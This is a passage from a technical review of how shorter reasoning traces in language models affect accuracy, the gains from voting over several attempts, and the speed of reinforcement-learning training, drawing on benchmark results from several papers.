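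|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.7%, 5,890 tokens | 42.3%, 2,023 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 59.6%, 4,741 tokens | 56.1%, 1,698 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4%, 6,132 tokens | 61.0%, 1,886 tokens |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.6%, 5,515 tokens | 62.0%, 2,919 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9%, 6,252 tokens | 62.7%, 1,476 tokens |

The smallest model gained 1.6 points while using about a third as many tokens. But ordinary reinforcement learning, without the new penalty, also brought it to 42.3%, with 4,461 tokens. So the training seems to account for the whole gain in accuracy, and the penalty then removed more than half of the remaining tokens at no cost. (The gain isn't far outside the noise either. Repeating the training three times gave a standard deviation of 0.9 points.)

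The test conditions also favoured short traces. Each response had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the original Qwen3-8B averaged 7,737 on AIME, so the limit must have cut off many of its attempts. A second version of the method raised Qwen3-8B's average from 61.9% to 68.3%, and the researchers attribute part of this gain to finishing within the limit. The gain therefore doesn't show whether the method raises the best accuracy the model can reach with more tokens. The limit's effect could be large, since Qwen3-Next's score rose from 60% to 88% when its limit went from 8,000 tokens to 32,000.

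Li and colleagues used a limit of 32,768 tokens, which makes their comparison fairer to long traces. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways. The average here covers five sets of mathematics problems, including both years of AIME:

| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.7% | 9,775 | 26.7% | 23.5% |
| Trained without a length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 | 32.5% | 24.3% |
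| Penalty spread evenly over the chunks | 53.4% | 4,676 | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Penalty mostly on unhelpful chunks | 53.4% | 3,486 | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Same fixed penalty on every chunk | 49.1% | 2,250 | 25.2% | 20.6% |

Moving the penalty onto unhelpful chunks cut the average from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 at equal accuracy. I find this more convincing than the comparison with the original model, because both versions had the same amount of training. The version without a length penalty rewarded chunks that made the correct answer more likely. It gained 4.8 of the 5.7 points and cut the trace by about 40%.

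An experiment by Xiang and colleagues, who trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same penalty, supports the same conclusion. DeepScaleR had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics, and R1-Distill hadn't. R1-Distill rose from 72% to 81% on MATH-500 and from 12% to 25% on AIME. DeepScaleR went from 81% to 80% on MATH-500 and from 22% to 24% on AIME. The two models finished with almost the same scores, so much of R1-Distill's improvement was probably the ordinary benefit of reinforcement learning, which DeepScaleR had already received. The test had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so fitting within it probably contributed too.

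DeepScaleR's savings were still large. Its average trace on MATH-500 fell from 2,326 tokens to 646, for a loss of one point.

### Hard problems lose first

Li and colleagues tested a fixed penalty on every chunk of reasoning, whether or not the chunk was useful. This produced the shortest traces in their results, but the model did worse on both years of AIME than it had before training. On AIME 2024, it scored 25.2%, against 32.5% for the version trained without a length penalty. Its score on MATH-500 was 83.7%, slightly above the original model's 83.4%, so testing only on easier problems would not have revealed the decline.

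Methods that train a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt show the same pattern. Li and colleagues tested one called L1 on a 7-billion-parameter model. The version that targets an exact length shortened the average trace from 8,283 tokens to 3,256 and lowered average accuracy from 64.2% to 59.0%. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on MATH-500 but by almost 9 on AIME 2024.

Xiang and colleagues tested models under limits of 512 to 4,096 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, their shortened version of DeepScaleR scored 40% higher on MATH-500 than the original because it more often finished within the limit. The gains under tight limits shrank as the problems got harder. With a 4,096-token limit, the shortened model still averaged 2,254 tokens on AIME, so a 1,024-token limit would have cut off many of its attempts too.

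Under a token limit, a shorter trace helps if it fits and the original doesn't. This happens at small budgets for easy problems and at larger budgets, if at all, for hard ones, because the model needs most of its tokens to solve them. The method partly allows for this, since the shortened model used over five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones.

### Repeated checks and needed steps

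Suppose a model has an answer that is correct with probability a, and it checks the answer once more. The check corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. On average, it changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × f − a × b

Suppose, with invented figures, that a check corrects 10% of wrong answers (f) and spoils 1% of right ones (b). On easy problems, where accuracy before the check (a) is 95%, the check lowers accuracy by about half a point, so removing it saves tokens and slightly raises accuracy. On hard problems, where a is 30%, the same check adds 6.7 points. A penalty that removes checks everywhere would therefore look harmless or even beneficial on an easy test.

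The wording of a trace doesn't show whether a check is useful or redundant. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* describes a trace in which the model writes "Wait" several times. The word appears at token 54, where the model finds that it has misread the problem, and again at token 1,273, where the model rechecks a step it has already confirmed and wastes about 700 tokens. Banning the word would remove the useful check along with the redundant one.

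Xiang and colleagues counted words and phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning in DeepScaleR's traces, before and after shortening. The shortened traces were 49% as long but kept only 34% of the phrases for verifying and 38% of those for backtracking, so the model cut checks and changes of direction more than the rest. They kept 45% of the planning phrases, slightly less than the overall length, although Xiang and colleagues say that planning was relatively well preserved. Repeated phrases fell to 47%. To me this looks like a fairly even cut with an extra reduction in checking, though keyword counts are a crude measure.

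Cutting a needed step does a different kind of damage, because later steps use its result. The clearest evidence comes from latent reasoning, which replaces written reasoning with hidden states. The model passes a list of numbers to its next step instead of a token, so one hidden step can replace several written tokens.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, compared latent reasoning methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the model scored 53.5% with written reasoning and 21.2% with none. Coconut, an earlier latent method, reached only 24.2%. Xie and colleagues' own method, which writes out the parts it can't compress reliably, scored 46.5% and cut the written tokens from 78 to 32. That is a loss of 7 points on easy problems, though the average loss over four arithmetic tests was only 2.8 points. The token counts leave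 out the hidden steps, so they overstate the saving somewhat, but the method also ran faster.

They then tested what the compression lost. Using Qwen3-4B on arithmetic problems with large numbers, they compressed random stretches of the reasoning, and accuracy fell from 54.7% to 17.3%. When they left the numbers as text and compressed only the words around them, accuracy was 51.8%. Part of the difference comes from compressing less, since keeping the numbers left about 80% of the original length, against 30% with random compression. Still, there isn't much to remove on this kind of problem. A model can rephrase or drop "so the total number of apples is", but if it loses an intermediate total, the final answer will probably be wrong.

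Deleting text from finished traces has smaller effects. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* removed a fifth of the tokens from Qwen3-4B's traces and had the model answer again from what was left. Removing the tokens that the model had been most confident about reduced correct answers on MATH problems by 2.6%, compared with 1.1% for random tokens. Finished traces evidently contain a lot of repetition. However, the model had already done all its reasoning, and the remaining text probably still contained most of the results, so answering from it was easier than solving the problem in fewer steps.

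Pushing the penalty too far can make traces longer. The same paper describes training runs in which the model started repeating itself, so its responses grew longer and its accuracy collapsed.

### How far the results carry to larger models

Most of the models in these training experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the problems come from school mathematics or contests. The larger Qwen3-32B lost 2.5 points of accuracy in *Correct, Concise and Complete* as its responses became 40% shorter. Outside mathematics, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-4B went from 59.6% to 60.6% on four tests of general knowledge, science and law after training on mathematics alone, while its average response shrank from 4,401 tokens to 935. The paper leaves programming and agent tasks for future work.

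AIME results are also noisy, because each year's set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Across three training runs of Qwen3-4B, the AIME score had a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Li and colleagues sample 16 responses per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the noise from having so few problems.

Comparisons with large commercial models can be misleading. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-8B with shortened reasoning beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at a similar number of tokens, by 62.7% to 54.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 35.1% in the same comparison, using 1,828 tokens on average. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it scored 91.4% and used 4,844. Qwen3-8B's lead at the low budget is therefore very weak evidence about which model can solve harder problems.

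Of the small models in these experiments, DeepScaleR is probably the best guide to what would happen at a leading laboratory, because it had already had extensive reinforcement learning before anyone shortened its traces. Its accuracy stayed roughly level in one experiment and fell 3.5 points in the other. Xiang and colleagues say that their method produces more efficient reasoners "but not necessarily better ones". I think that is right for single attempts. The large savings in tokens look real, but a well-trained model with enough tokens to finish would already have most of the gains in accuracy.

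## Experiments that spend the saved tokens on more attempts

Shortening a well-trained model's reasoning traces rarely makes a single attempt more accurate, but it frees tokens for more attempts. Whether several short attempts beat a single long one depends on how the user picks the final answer and how often the attempts fail on the same problems.

### Three short attempts or one long one

Suppose, with invented figures, that one full-length attempt succeeds 50% of the time. A method cuts the trace to a third of its length and lowers accuracy to 45%, so three short attempts use as many tokens as one full-length attempt. If the attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the chance of success is 1 − 0.55³, or 83.4%.

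A vote does much worse. At least two of the three attempts are right only 42.5% of the time (3 × 0.45² × 0.55 + 0.45³). If the model's wrong answers always agree, the vote is right only in those cases, which makes it worse than the single long attempt. If the wrong answers always differ, exactly one correct attempt produces a three-way tie, and picking at random among the three raises the vote's accuracy to 56.1%.

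The attempts also may not be independent. In the extreme case, the model solves the same 45% of problems every time and never solves the rest, so extra attempts solve no additional problems.

| Way of choosing among three short attempts | Independent attempts | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 83.4% | 45% |
| Vote, wrong answers always differ | 56.1% | 45% |
| Vote, wrong answers always agree | 42.5% | 45% |

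Real models fall in between, because their chance of success varies from problem to problem. Suppose the short attempts succeed 80% of the time on half the problems and 10% on the other half, which again averages 45%. With a perfect checker, three attempts solve 63% of the problems. With a vote, they solve 46% if wrong answers agree, because voting raises accuracy on the easy half from 80% to 90% but lowers it on the hard half from 10% to 3%.

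With unlimited attempts, this vote would solve every easy problem and no hard ones, so its ceiling is 50%. With a perfect checker, the ceiling is 100%, because the model solves each problem at least occasionally. Shorter attempts bring a user closer to the ceiling on the same token budget. This is again the shift from P(C) to P(eC). They don't move the ceiling unless shortening also changes the success rates.

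### Splitting the same tokens among several traces

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, compared one long reasoning trace with a vote among several shorter ones, using three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. To get a long trace, they replaced the end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model wrote it. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and scored 82.2%. Its score rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but at about 16,000 tokens it had fallen to 70.3%. With 16,000 tokens divided among independent attempts and a vote on the answer, the model scored about 92%.

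That 22-point gap exaggerates the advantage of short traces. The model had finished after 385 tokens, but the experiment forced it to write about 40 times as much, which users would have no good reason to do.

Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, made a fairer comparison by raising the token limit and letting the model stop when it wanted to. In their voting runs, each attempt had a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

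| Total token limit | 1.5B model, one trace | 1.5B model, vote | 7B model, one trace | 7B model, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 49.2% | – | 67.4% | – |
| 32,000 | 50.9% | 49.3% (2 attempts) | 68.8% | 67.6% (2 attempts) |
| 64,000 | 50.5% | 55.4% (4 attempts) | 69.5% | 72.4% (4 attempts) |
| 128,000 | 49.8% | 60.4% (8 attempts) | 68.9% | 76.4% (8 attempts) |

The token figures in the table are limits, and a single trace usually ends long before 128,000 tokens, so the table doesn't show that voting gets more out of each token. It does show that a model that has stopped improving with longer traces can still improve a lot with more attempts. The level at which a single trace stops improving is therefore a poor estimate of the best the model can do.

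The single-trace curve is flat, so halving the tokens in one trace doesn't improve accuracy. But going from four votes to eight added 5 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one. A method that halved each trace without changing its accuracy would let the user run eight votes with the tokens that four used, and so gain those points.

Wen and colleagues investigated why single traces stall by giving the model the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of traces that had led to wrong answers and letting it continue. The longer the flawed beginning, the less often the model reached the right answer. A fresh attempt avoids this problem because it starts from the question alone.

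In the table, voting between two attempts is no better than making one, since neither answer can outvote the other. Wen and colleagues' own method does better than voting. It trains a model to write several reasoning paths in parallel and then read all of them before it answers. With two paths, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.9%, and with eight it scored 63.2%, about 3 points more than voting.

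However, splitting a small token budget among many paths lowers accuracy. With a total of 8,000 tokens on AIME 2024, this method scored 27.1% with two paths, 18.1% with four and 7.9% with eight, because eight paths leave only 1,000 tokens each. With 128,000 tokens, eight paths scored highest, at 48.1%. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, for a fixed token total, the accuracy of a vote varied substantially with the number and length of the paths. So if a model needs fewer tokens per path, adding paths starts to improve accuracy at a smaller budget.

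### Stopping when the first attempts finish

Another way to get cheaper attempts is to leave the model alone and abandon the attempts that run long. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 attempts per question from four open models and compared the longest, a random one and the shortest. The averages below cover AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, another school mathematics contest:

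| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 28.9% | 47.7% | 63.4% |
| R1-32B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 58.9% | 78.2% | 83.3% |

Hard questions still need more reasoning. Nemotron used 16,600 tokens on average on the hardest third of the questions and 5,700 on the easiest third. But when one attempt is much longer than the others at the same question, it is more often wrong.

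Finding the shortest attempt takes many tokens, though, because the model has to run all 20 attempts until the first one finishes. Nemotron uses about 142,000 tokens per question this way, more than 11 times as many as in one ordinary attempt. The method should therefore be compared with other ways of using many attempts, such as voting.

Hassid and colleagues turn the observation into a procedure called short-m@k:

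1. The model starts k attempts at the question in parallel.
2. As soon as m attempts have finished reasoning, the system stops the others.
3. The system takes the most common answer among those m, and breaks ties in favour of the shortest trace.

With k = 5 and m = 1, if the first attempt to finish takes 7,000 tokens, the five attempts use 35,000 in total. An ordinary vote requires all five to finish, and the slowest alone might take 20,000 tokens.

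Taking only the first attempt to finish (m = 1) worked best at small budgets. With Nemotron, it reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that ordinary voting needed, and it stayed ahead at every budget tested. With the other models, it was ahead only at smaller budgets. Ordinary voting did better above 45,000 tokens per question for R1-32B, 60,000 for QwQ-32B and 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

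Waiting for three attempts (m = 3) beat ordinary voting at all budgets, by about 2 points for QwQ-32B at 80,000 tokens and about 4 points for DeepSeek-R1 at 100,000. With R1-32B and five attempts, it scored higher than ordinary voting and also finished 33% sooner.

Part of the advantage depends on running the attempts in parallel. If the hardware can't do that, the system can run them one after another and stop each attempt once it grows longer than the m-th shortest so far. This saves fewer tokens, because the first m attempts have to run to the end. Both versions still beat voting at low budgets, and the version with m = 3 also beat it at higher budgets.

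The procedure clearly raises the score at a fixed budget. It is less clear whether it raises the highest score a model can reach, because Hassid and colleagues compared at most 10 attempts per question, and voting might reach the same score with many more. For DeepSeek-R1, the version with m = 3 nearly matched pass@k at every number of attempts, so even a perfect checker would have added little.

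Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtues of Brevity*, tested the simplest version, which takes the shortest of five attempts, on 400 AIME questions and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| Model | AIME, one attempt | AIME, shortest of five | AIME, vote of five | Code, one attempt | Code, shortest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 89.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% | 79.2% |
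| Grok-3-mini | 81.0% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.5% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

On AIME, choosing the shortest attempt did about as well as voting and used fewer tokens. It also works with only two attempts, which are too few for a vote. Voting doesn't apply to the programming problems, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. The shortest program can still be chosen, but doing so raised the score by 2.7 points for one model, 0.9 for another and not at all for Grok-3-mini. Length is evidently a weaker signal for code, and running tests on the programs would probably be a better way to choose.

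Zheng and colleagues ask every attempt for a trial answer at regular intervals and count the votes. They drop attempts that keep disagreeing with the leading answer, and stop all of them once the same answer has led for several checks in a row. On average, the answer that eventually won first took the lead at 31% of the length of the longest trace. With 64 attempts from Qwen3-0.6B, the method cut the total from 946,000 tokens per question to 735,000, while accuracy went from 22.8% to 23.3%. Dropping attempts that disagree makes sense when a vote decides the answer, but with a checker, this could discard the only correct attempt.

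### More attempts from a model trained to be brief

The stopping rules above work on unchanged models. Testing the reinvestment view also requires training a model to write less, then giving it more attempts with the same total number of tokens.

Hassid and colleagues trained a model to reason more briefly, but they measured its accuracy on single attempts and didn't spend the saved tokens on more. They sampled 10 answers to each of 1,000 questions and trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest, the longest or a random answer to each. The copy trained on the shortest answers averaged 57.9% on the three contests, against 56.3% for the copy trained on random ones. It used only 5.8% fewer tokens, so 17 attempts from it would use about as many tokens as 16 from the random copy.

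The stronger methods in the previous section save far more tokens. In one experiment, DeepScaleR-1.5B used 64% fewer tokens and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. The same number of tokens would then allow 2.8 times as many attempts. If each doubling of the votes added 5 points, as it did for Wen and colleagues' model of the same size, the extra votes would add about 7 points, twice the loss. This estimate combines different models and tests, and it assumes that the shortened model's mistakes are no more alike than the original's.

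That assumption may fail, because shortening may narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the problems are easy and half are hard. The original model solves easy problems 80% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, while the shortened model always solves the easy ones and never solves the hard ones. Both score 50% with one attempt per problem. With eight attempts and a perfect checker, the original reaches about 92%, while the shortened model stays at 50% however many attempts it gets.

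In this example, shortening cuts the pass@k ceiling from 100% to 50%, but a test of single attempts wouldn't reveal the drop. Voting might not reveal it either, because the original model's voting ceiling is also 50% if its wrong answers to each hard problem are the same. The drop would then matter only to users who can check answers, such as a mathematician whose software verifies proofs.

The fixed length penalty in Li and colleagues' experiment suggests this could happen, since it lowered accuracy on AIME but not on the easier MATH-500. But a model that solves a hard problem less often per attempt may still solve it more often with the same number of tokens, if the user has a way to check answers. Suppose shortening cuts the success rate from 20% to 10% and the tokens per attempt to a third. Three attempts then give a 27% chance of success, against 20% for one attempt by the original model.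 Measuring pass@k with many attempts, before and after shortening, would show which problems the model can no longer solve at all.

### Questions that don't need more attempts

Extra attempts are useful only on some problems. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, ran four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven tests, with up to 128 attempts per question. As the number of attempts grew, most questions followed one of four patterns:

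- The model was always right.
- The model was always wrong.
- Accuracy rose towards 100%.
- Accuracy fell towards zero, as on the hard half of the problems in the voting example.

Accuracy on some questions keeps rising with more attempts, and those questions determine how many attempts give the best score on the whole test. The other questions then get far more attempts than they can use. This happened in 79 of the 84 combinations of model, test and method of choosing the answer. In 78 of those 79, the average question needed less than half of the attempts it was given. For Qwen3-4B with voting on MATH-500, it needed only 6% of them.

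Wang, Zhang and Wang also built LANBO, a predictor that sets the number of attempts for each question before the model starts to answer. It uses the model's activations after the model has processed the question. A small network for each layer predicts how many attempts the question needs, and LANBO combines these predictions, giving more weight to the layers whose predictions were most accurate on validation questions.

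With Qwen3-4B, LANBO cut peak memory per question by 43% to 90% across the seven tests, and total time by 21% to 60%. Accuracy stayed within 1 point of ordinary voting. Other methods, which sample in small batches and stop once the answers look settled, also saved memory, but they usually took longer than ordinary voting because they didn't run all the attempts at once.

LANBO is a probe, like the early-stopping probes in the previous section, but it skips whole attempts instead of cutting traces short. On these tests it mostly reached the same score with fewer attempts. Ordinary voting was already using the number of attempts that gave the best result, and in most cases accuracy had levelled off by 128 attempts, with less than a point gained from the last doubling. Users who can already run that many attempts therefore have little to gain from running more. With a smaller token budget, moving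 attempts to the questions that need them should raise the score at that budget.

### When memory runs out

Running attempts in parallel takes little extra time until the chip's memory fills up. Wen and colleagues found that generating 16 traces in parallel with their small model took less than twice as long as generating one. For each token in an unfinished trace, the chip stores intermediate results that later tokens need, so memory use grows with both the number of traces and their length.

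Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, ran 256 traces at once on one contest problem. The memory filled, some traces had to wait, and the answer took about three times as long. One Nvidia B300 chip needed several hours to run 512 traces from an 8-billion-parameter model on an AIME problem. If each trace is half as long, about twice as many fit in memory, so a user with a deadline can run more of them before any have to wait.

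Yang and colleagues' method, Gambit, also keeps up to 256 traces in memory, but it is more selective about which ones. A small network scores each trace from the model's activations while the model writes it. At regular intervals, Gambit drops the 16 lowest-scoring traces and starts new branches from the 16 highest-scoring ones. Each branch continues from its parent's text, so the model doesn't generate that text again.

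On HMMT 2024, Qwen3-4B scored 50.8% with an ordinary vote among 256 traces, using 7.6 million tokens per question. Gambit scored 65.0% with 3.0 million. An earlier method that uses the same scoring network to drop traces, but doesn't branch, scored 61.7% with 4.0 million, so most of the improvement came from identifying bad traces. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On AIME 2025, Gambit beat the ordinary vote by one problem with the same model.

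Wang, Zhang and Wang's curves were so flat by 128 traces that an ordinary vote among 256 is probably close to the best voting can do. Gambit's result on HMMT 2024 therefore looks better than ordinary voting could achieve with any number of traces, and the improvement comes from the scoring network, which acts as a rough checker.

However, Gambit may not solve many problems that the model could never solve without it. On one hard AIME problem, about 6% of 64 independent attempts were right. When Yang and colleagues branched 64 times from the highest-scoring partial trace, 87.5% were right. A perfect checker would have found the correct answer among the original 64 attempts, but branching made that answer common enough to win a vote.

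Gambit's finished traces are also long. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2026, their median length was 35,800 tokens, including the text each branch inherited, compared with 16,500 for the method that only drops traces. Gambit saves tokens by abandoning weak traces and sharing the beginnings of strong ones, and it uses some of the saved tokens to let more of the strong traces run long.

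## Shorter traces in reinforcement-learning runs: speed and ceiling

In reinforcement learning, as in the voting experiments, a model makes many attempts at each problem, but the developer uses them to train the model rather than to choose an answer. Shorter traces let the developer fit more training into the same time, which helps only if the model is still improving and learns as much from short traces as from long ones.

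### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. One step of their standard set-up goes as follows:

1. The model attempts 48 problems 16 times each, which gives 768 rollouts of up to about 14,000 tokens.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each rollout a score of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
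3. The trainer compares each score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so the right attempts are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below.
4. The trainer changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write like the attempts above the average and less likely to write like the others.

The updated model then writes the next batch. If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, none is above or below the average, and the model learns nothing from them.

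Generating rollouts usually takes most of the time in a reinforcement-learning run. The model produces each rollout one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. The training step takes less time because it can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together.

The share of training time spent generating responses varies widely. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 84% to 91% for 32-billion-parameter models with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 70% at 16,000 tokens. *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 65% across four training algorithms with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The lowest figures, 49% on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with longer reasoning, are a survey's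 own measurements, in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026).

Length explains part of the variation. Gholipour and colleagues also list model size, the number of attempts per problem, how the system schedules its work, and the time needed to check answers, which is longer for a large set of software tests than for comparing two numbers. The share can also rise during a run as responses get longer. In one run that He and colleagues studied, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens in 320 steps.

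### What halving the rollouts saves

If rollouts take a share r of each step and a method makes them s times faster, the whole step becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − r) + r / s)

With r = 0.91 and s = 2, the new step takes 0.09 + 0.455 = 0.545 of the old time, so it is 1.83 times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for the other measurements.

| Measurement | Rollout share | Speed-up if rollout time halves |
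|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, limit of 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | over 1.90 |
| He and colleagues, mathematics, 16,000 tokens | 91% | 1.83 |
| He and colleagues, code, 16,000 tokens | 84% | 1.72 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 16,000 tokens | up to 70% | up to 1.54 |
| Chang and colleagues, average | 65% | 1.48 |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% | 1.41 |
| Gholipour and colleagues, shorter responses | 49% | 1.32 |

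The calculation leaves the time for everything else unchanged. This slightly underestimates the time saved by shorter traces, because the trainer also has fewer tokens to process.

An experiment by Chang and colleagues provides a check on the formula, although it made traces faster to generate rather than shorter. Their system stores earlier rollouts and uses them to guess the next several tokens, which the model then verifies in one pass. With GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, this cut rollout time from 31.8 seconds to 15.4 and the whole step from 42.9 seconds to 26.2. That made the step 1.64 times faster, close to the 1.62 that the formula gives. With another algorithm, DAPO, rollouts took only 54% of the step and became 1.4 times faster, so the whole step became only 1.19 times faster.

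Developers who already speed up rollouts in this way have less to gain from shortening traces. Under GRPO, rollouts took 74% of each training step before the change and 59% after it. Halving the traces would have made the original step 1.59 times faster, but the improved one only 1.42 times faster. He and colleagues combine a similar guessing method with better scheduling and report training up to 2.6 times faster.

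Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, report shorter traces without any length penalty. They trained small "looped" models, which run each token through the same layers several times before writing it. Ordinary GRPO gives credit only to the last pass, but their method spreads it over all the passes. Responses became much shorter than under GRPO, and 140 training steps took 49.1 hours instead of 54.4.

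The models also became more accurate. The larger one, with 2.6 billion parameters, averaged 51.2% on five mathematics tests, compared with 42.5% after GRPO. Both runs had the same number of steps, so the gain didn't come from using the five hours saved for more training. The better credit assignment probably made the responses both more accurate and shorter. The tests' token limits, which were at most 3,072, also favoured shorter responses.

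### The longest rollout sets the pace

The formula assumes that halving the average length of the traces halves the time spent on rollouts. In the simplest systems, where the trainer waits for the whole batch, this is true only if the longest traces get shorter too.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a batch has 15 rollouts of 2,000 tokens and one of 16,000, all written in parallel at the same speed:

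| Change | Total tokens | Length of the wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46,000 | 16,000 |
| Halve the 15 short rollouts | 31,000 | 16,000 |
| Halve only the long one | 38,000 | 8,000 |

Halving the length of the long rollout halves the wait, while halving the short ones saves no time, even though it removes a third of all the tokens, about twice as many as halving the long one does.

Real batches are often this uneven. Zhang and colleagues found that 80% of the responses in one batch ended within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% could run up to the limit. In a 64-chip run that He and colleagues monitored, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase.

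Methods that mainly shorten traces on easy problems may therefore do little to speed up training. The length penalty that Xiang and colleagues designed, for example, is strongest on problems the model always solves. That saves money in deployment without much risk to accuracy, but in a training batch those traces are probably already among the first to finish, and the trainer would still have to wait for the traces on hard problems.

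Developers can reduce the waiting by changing the schedule. Zhang and colleagues' system starts more problems than the chips can handle at once and updates the model as soon as enough responses have finished, which cut idle time from 74% to under 6%. Khatri and colleagues have some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model. The generating chips switch to the new weights as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of a trace. In such systems the total number of tokens matters more than the longest rollout, so shortening easy traces does speed up training. However, some of the training data comes from slightly older versions of the model, and too much of it can make training unstable.

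When separate groups of chips write rollouts and update the model, the developer also has to rebalance the groups to get the full saving. Khatri and colleagues used 64 chips to write rollouts and 16 to update the model. If every trace were half as long, 32 chips could write the same number of rollouts, so 48 chips in total could do the work of 80. Redistributing all 80 between the two tasks would make training about 1.67 times as fast. If the split stayed at 64 and 16, the chips updating the model could become the bottleneck, and much of the saving would be lost.

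A method that halves the time per step but doubles the number of steps saves no time. Gholipour and colleagues therefore define efficiency as the cost of reaching a stated level of quality, which is the number of steps times the cost per step. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 report both faster rollouts and less rollout work to learn the same amount.

### ScaleRL's training curves

Khatri and colleagues measured how scores rise over a whole training run. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), and the longest run used 100,000. They held back 1,000 problems from training and tested the model on these every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve:

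R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of training needed for half of the eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A lower C_mid or a higher B therefore gets the model to its ceiling sooner without raising the ceiling.

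Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and results from the remaining 50,000 closely followed it. They treat differences in A of up to 0.02 as noise because three repetitions of one run gave values within about 0.015 of each other.

They used the curve to compare training recipes. Some changes raised the ceiling, A, considerably. In an early recipe, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one choice at a time. Most of these versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it.

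We can also use the fitted curves to estimate the benefit of faster rollouts. The table applies the factor of 1.67 from above to two versions of ScaleRL with different limits on rollout length, and assumes that shorter traces change only the speed of training. It gives the share of the eventual gain that the model has made.

| GPU-hours | 14,000-token limit | Same, 1.67 times faster | 32,000-token limit | Same, 1.67 times faster |
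|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 49% | 72% | 5% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 44% | 68% |
| 50,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 94% | 98% |

If training eventually adds 30 points to the score, faster rollouts raise the short-limit run's score by about 7 points at 2,500 GPU-hours, about 1 point at 10,000, and almost nothing at 50,000. As with saving reasoning tokens, the speedup helps while the score is still rising but not once it has leveled off.

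However, a developer whose run has plateaued can switch to another recipe. In ScaleRL, the recipes with higher ceilings often took longer to reach them. Increasing the batch from 768 rollouts to 2,048 raised the ceiling, A, from 0.610 to 0.645, but it also raised C_mid from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 10,900. Faster rollouts would let more developers use such recipes, so they can raise the best score a developer reaches even if they don't raise any one recipe's ceiling. This follows from the fitted curves, but Khatri and colleagues didn't test it by shortening traces.

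### Length penalties and length limits

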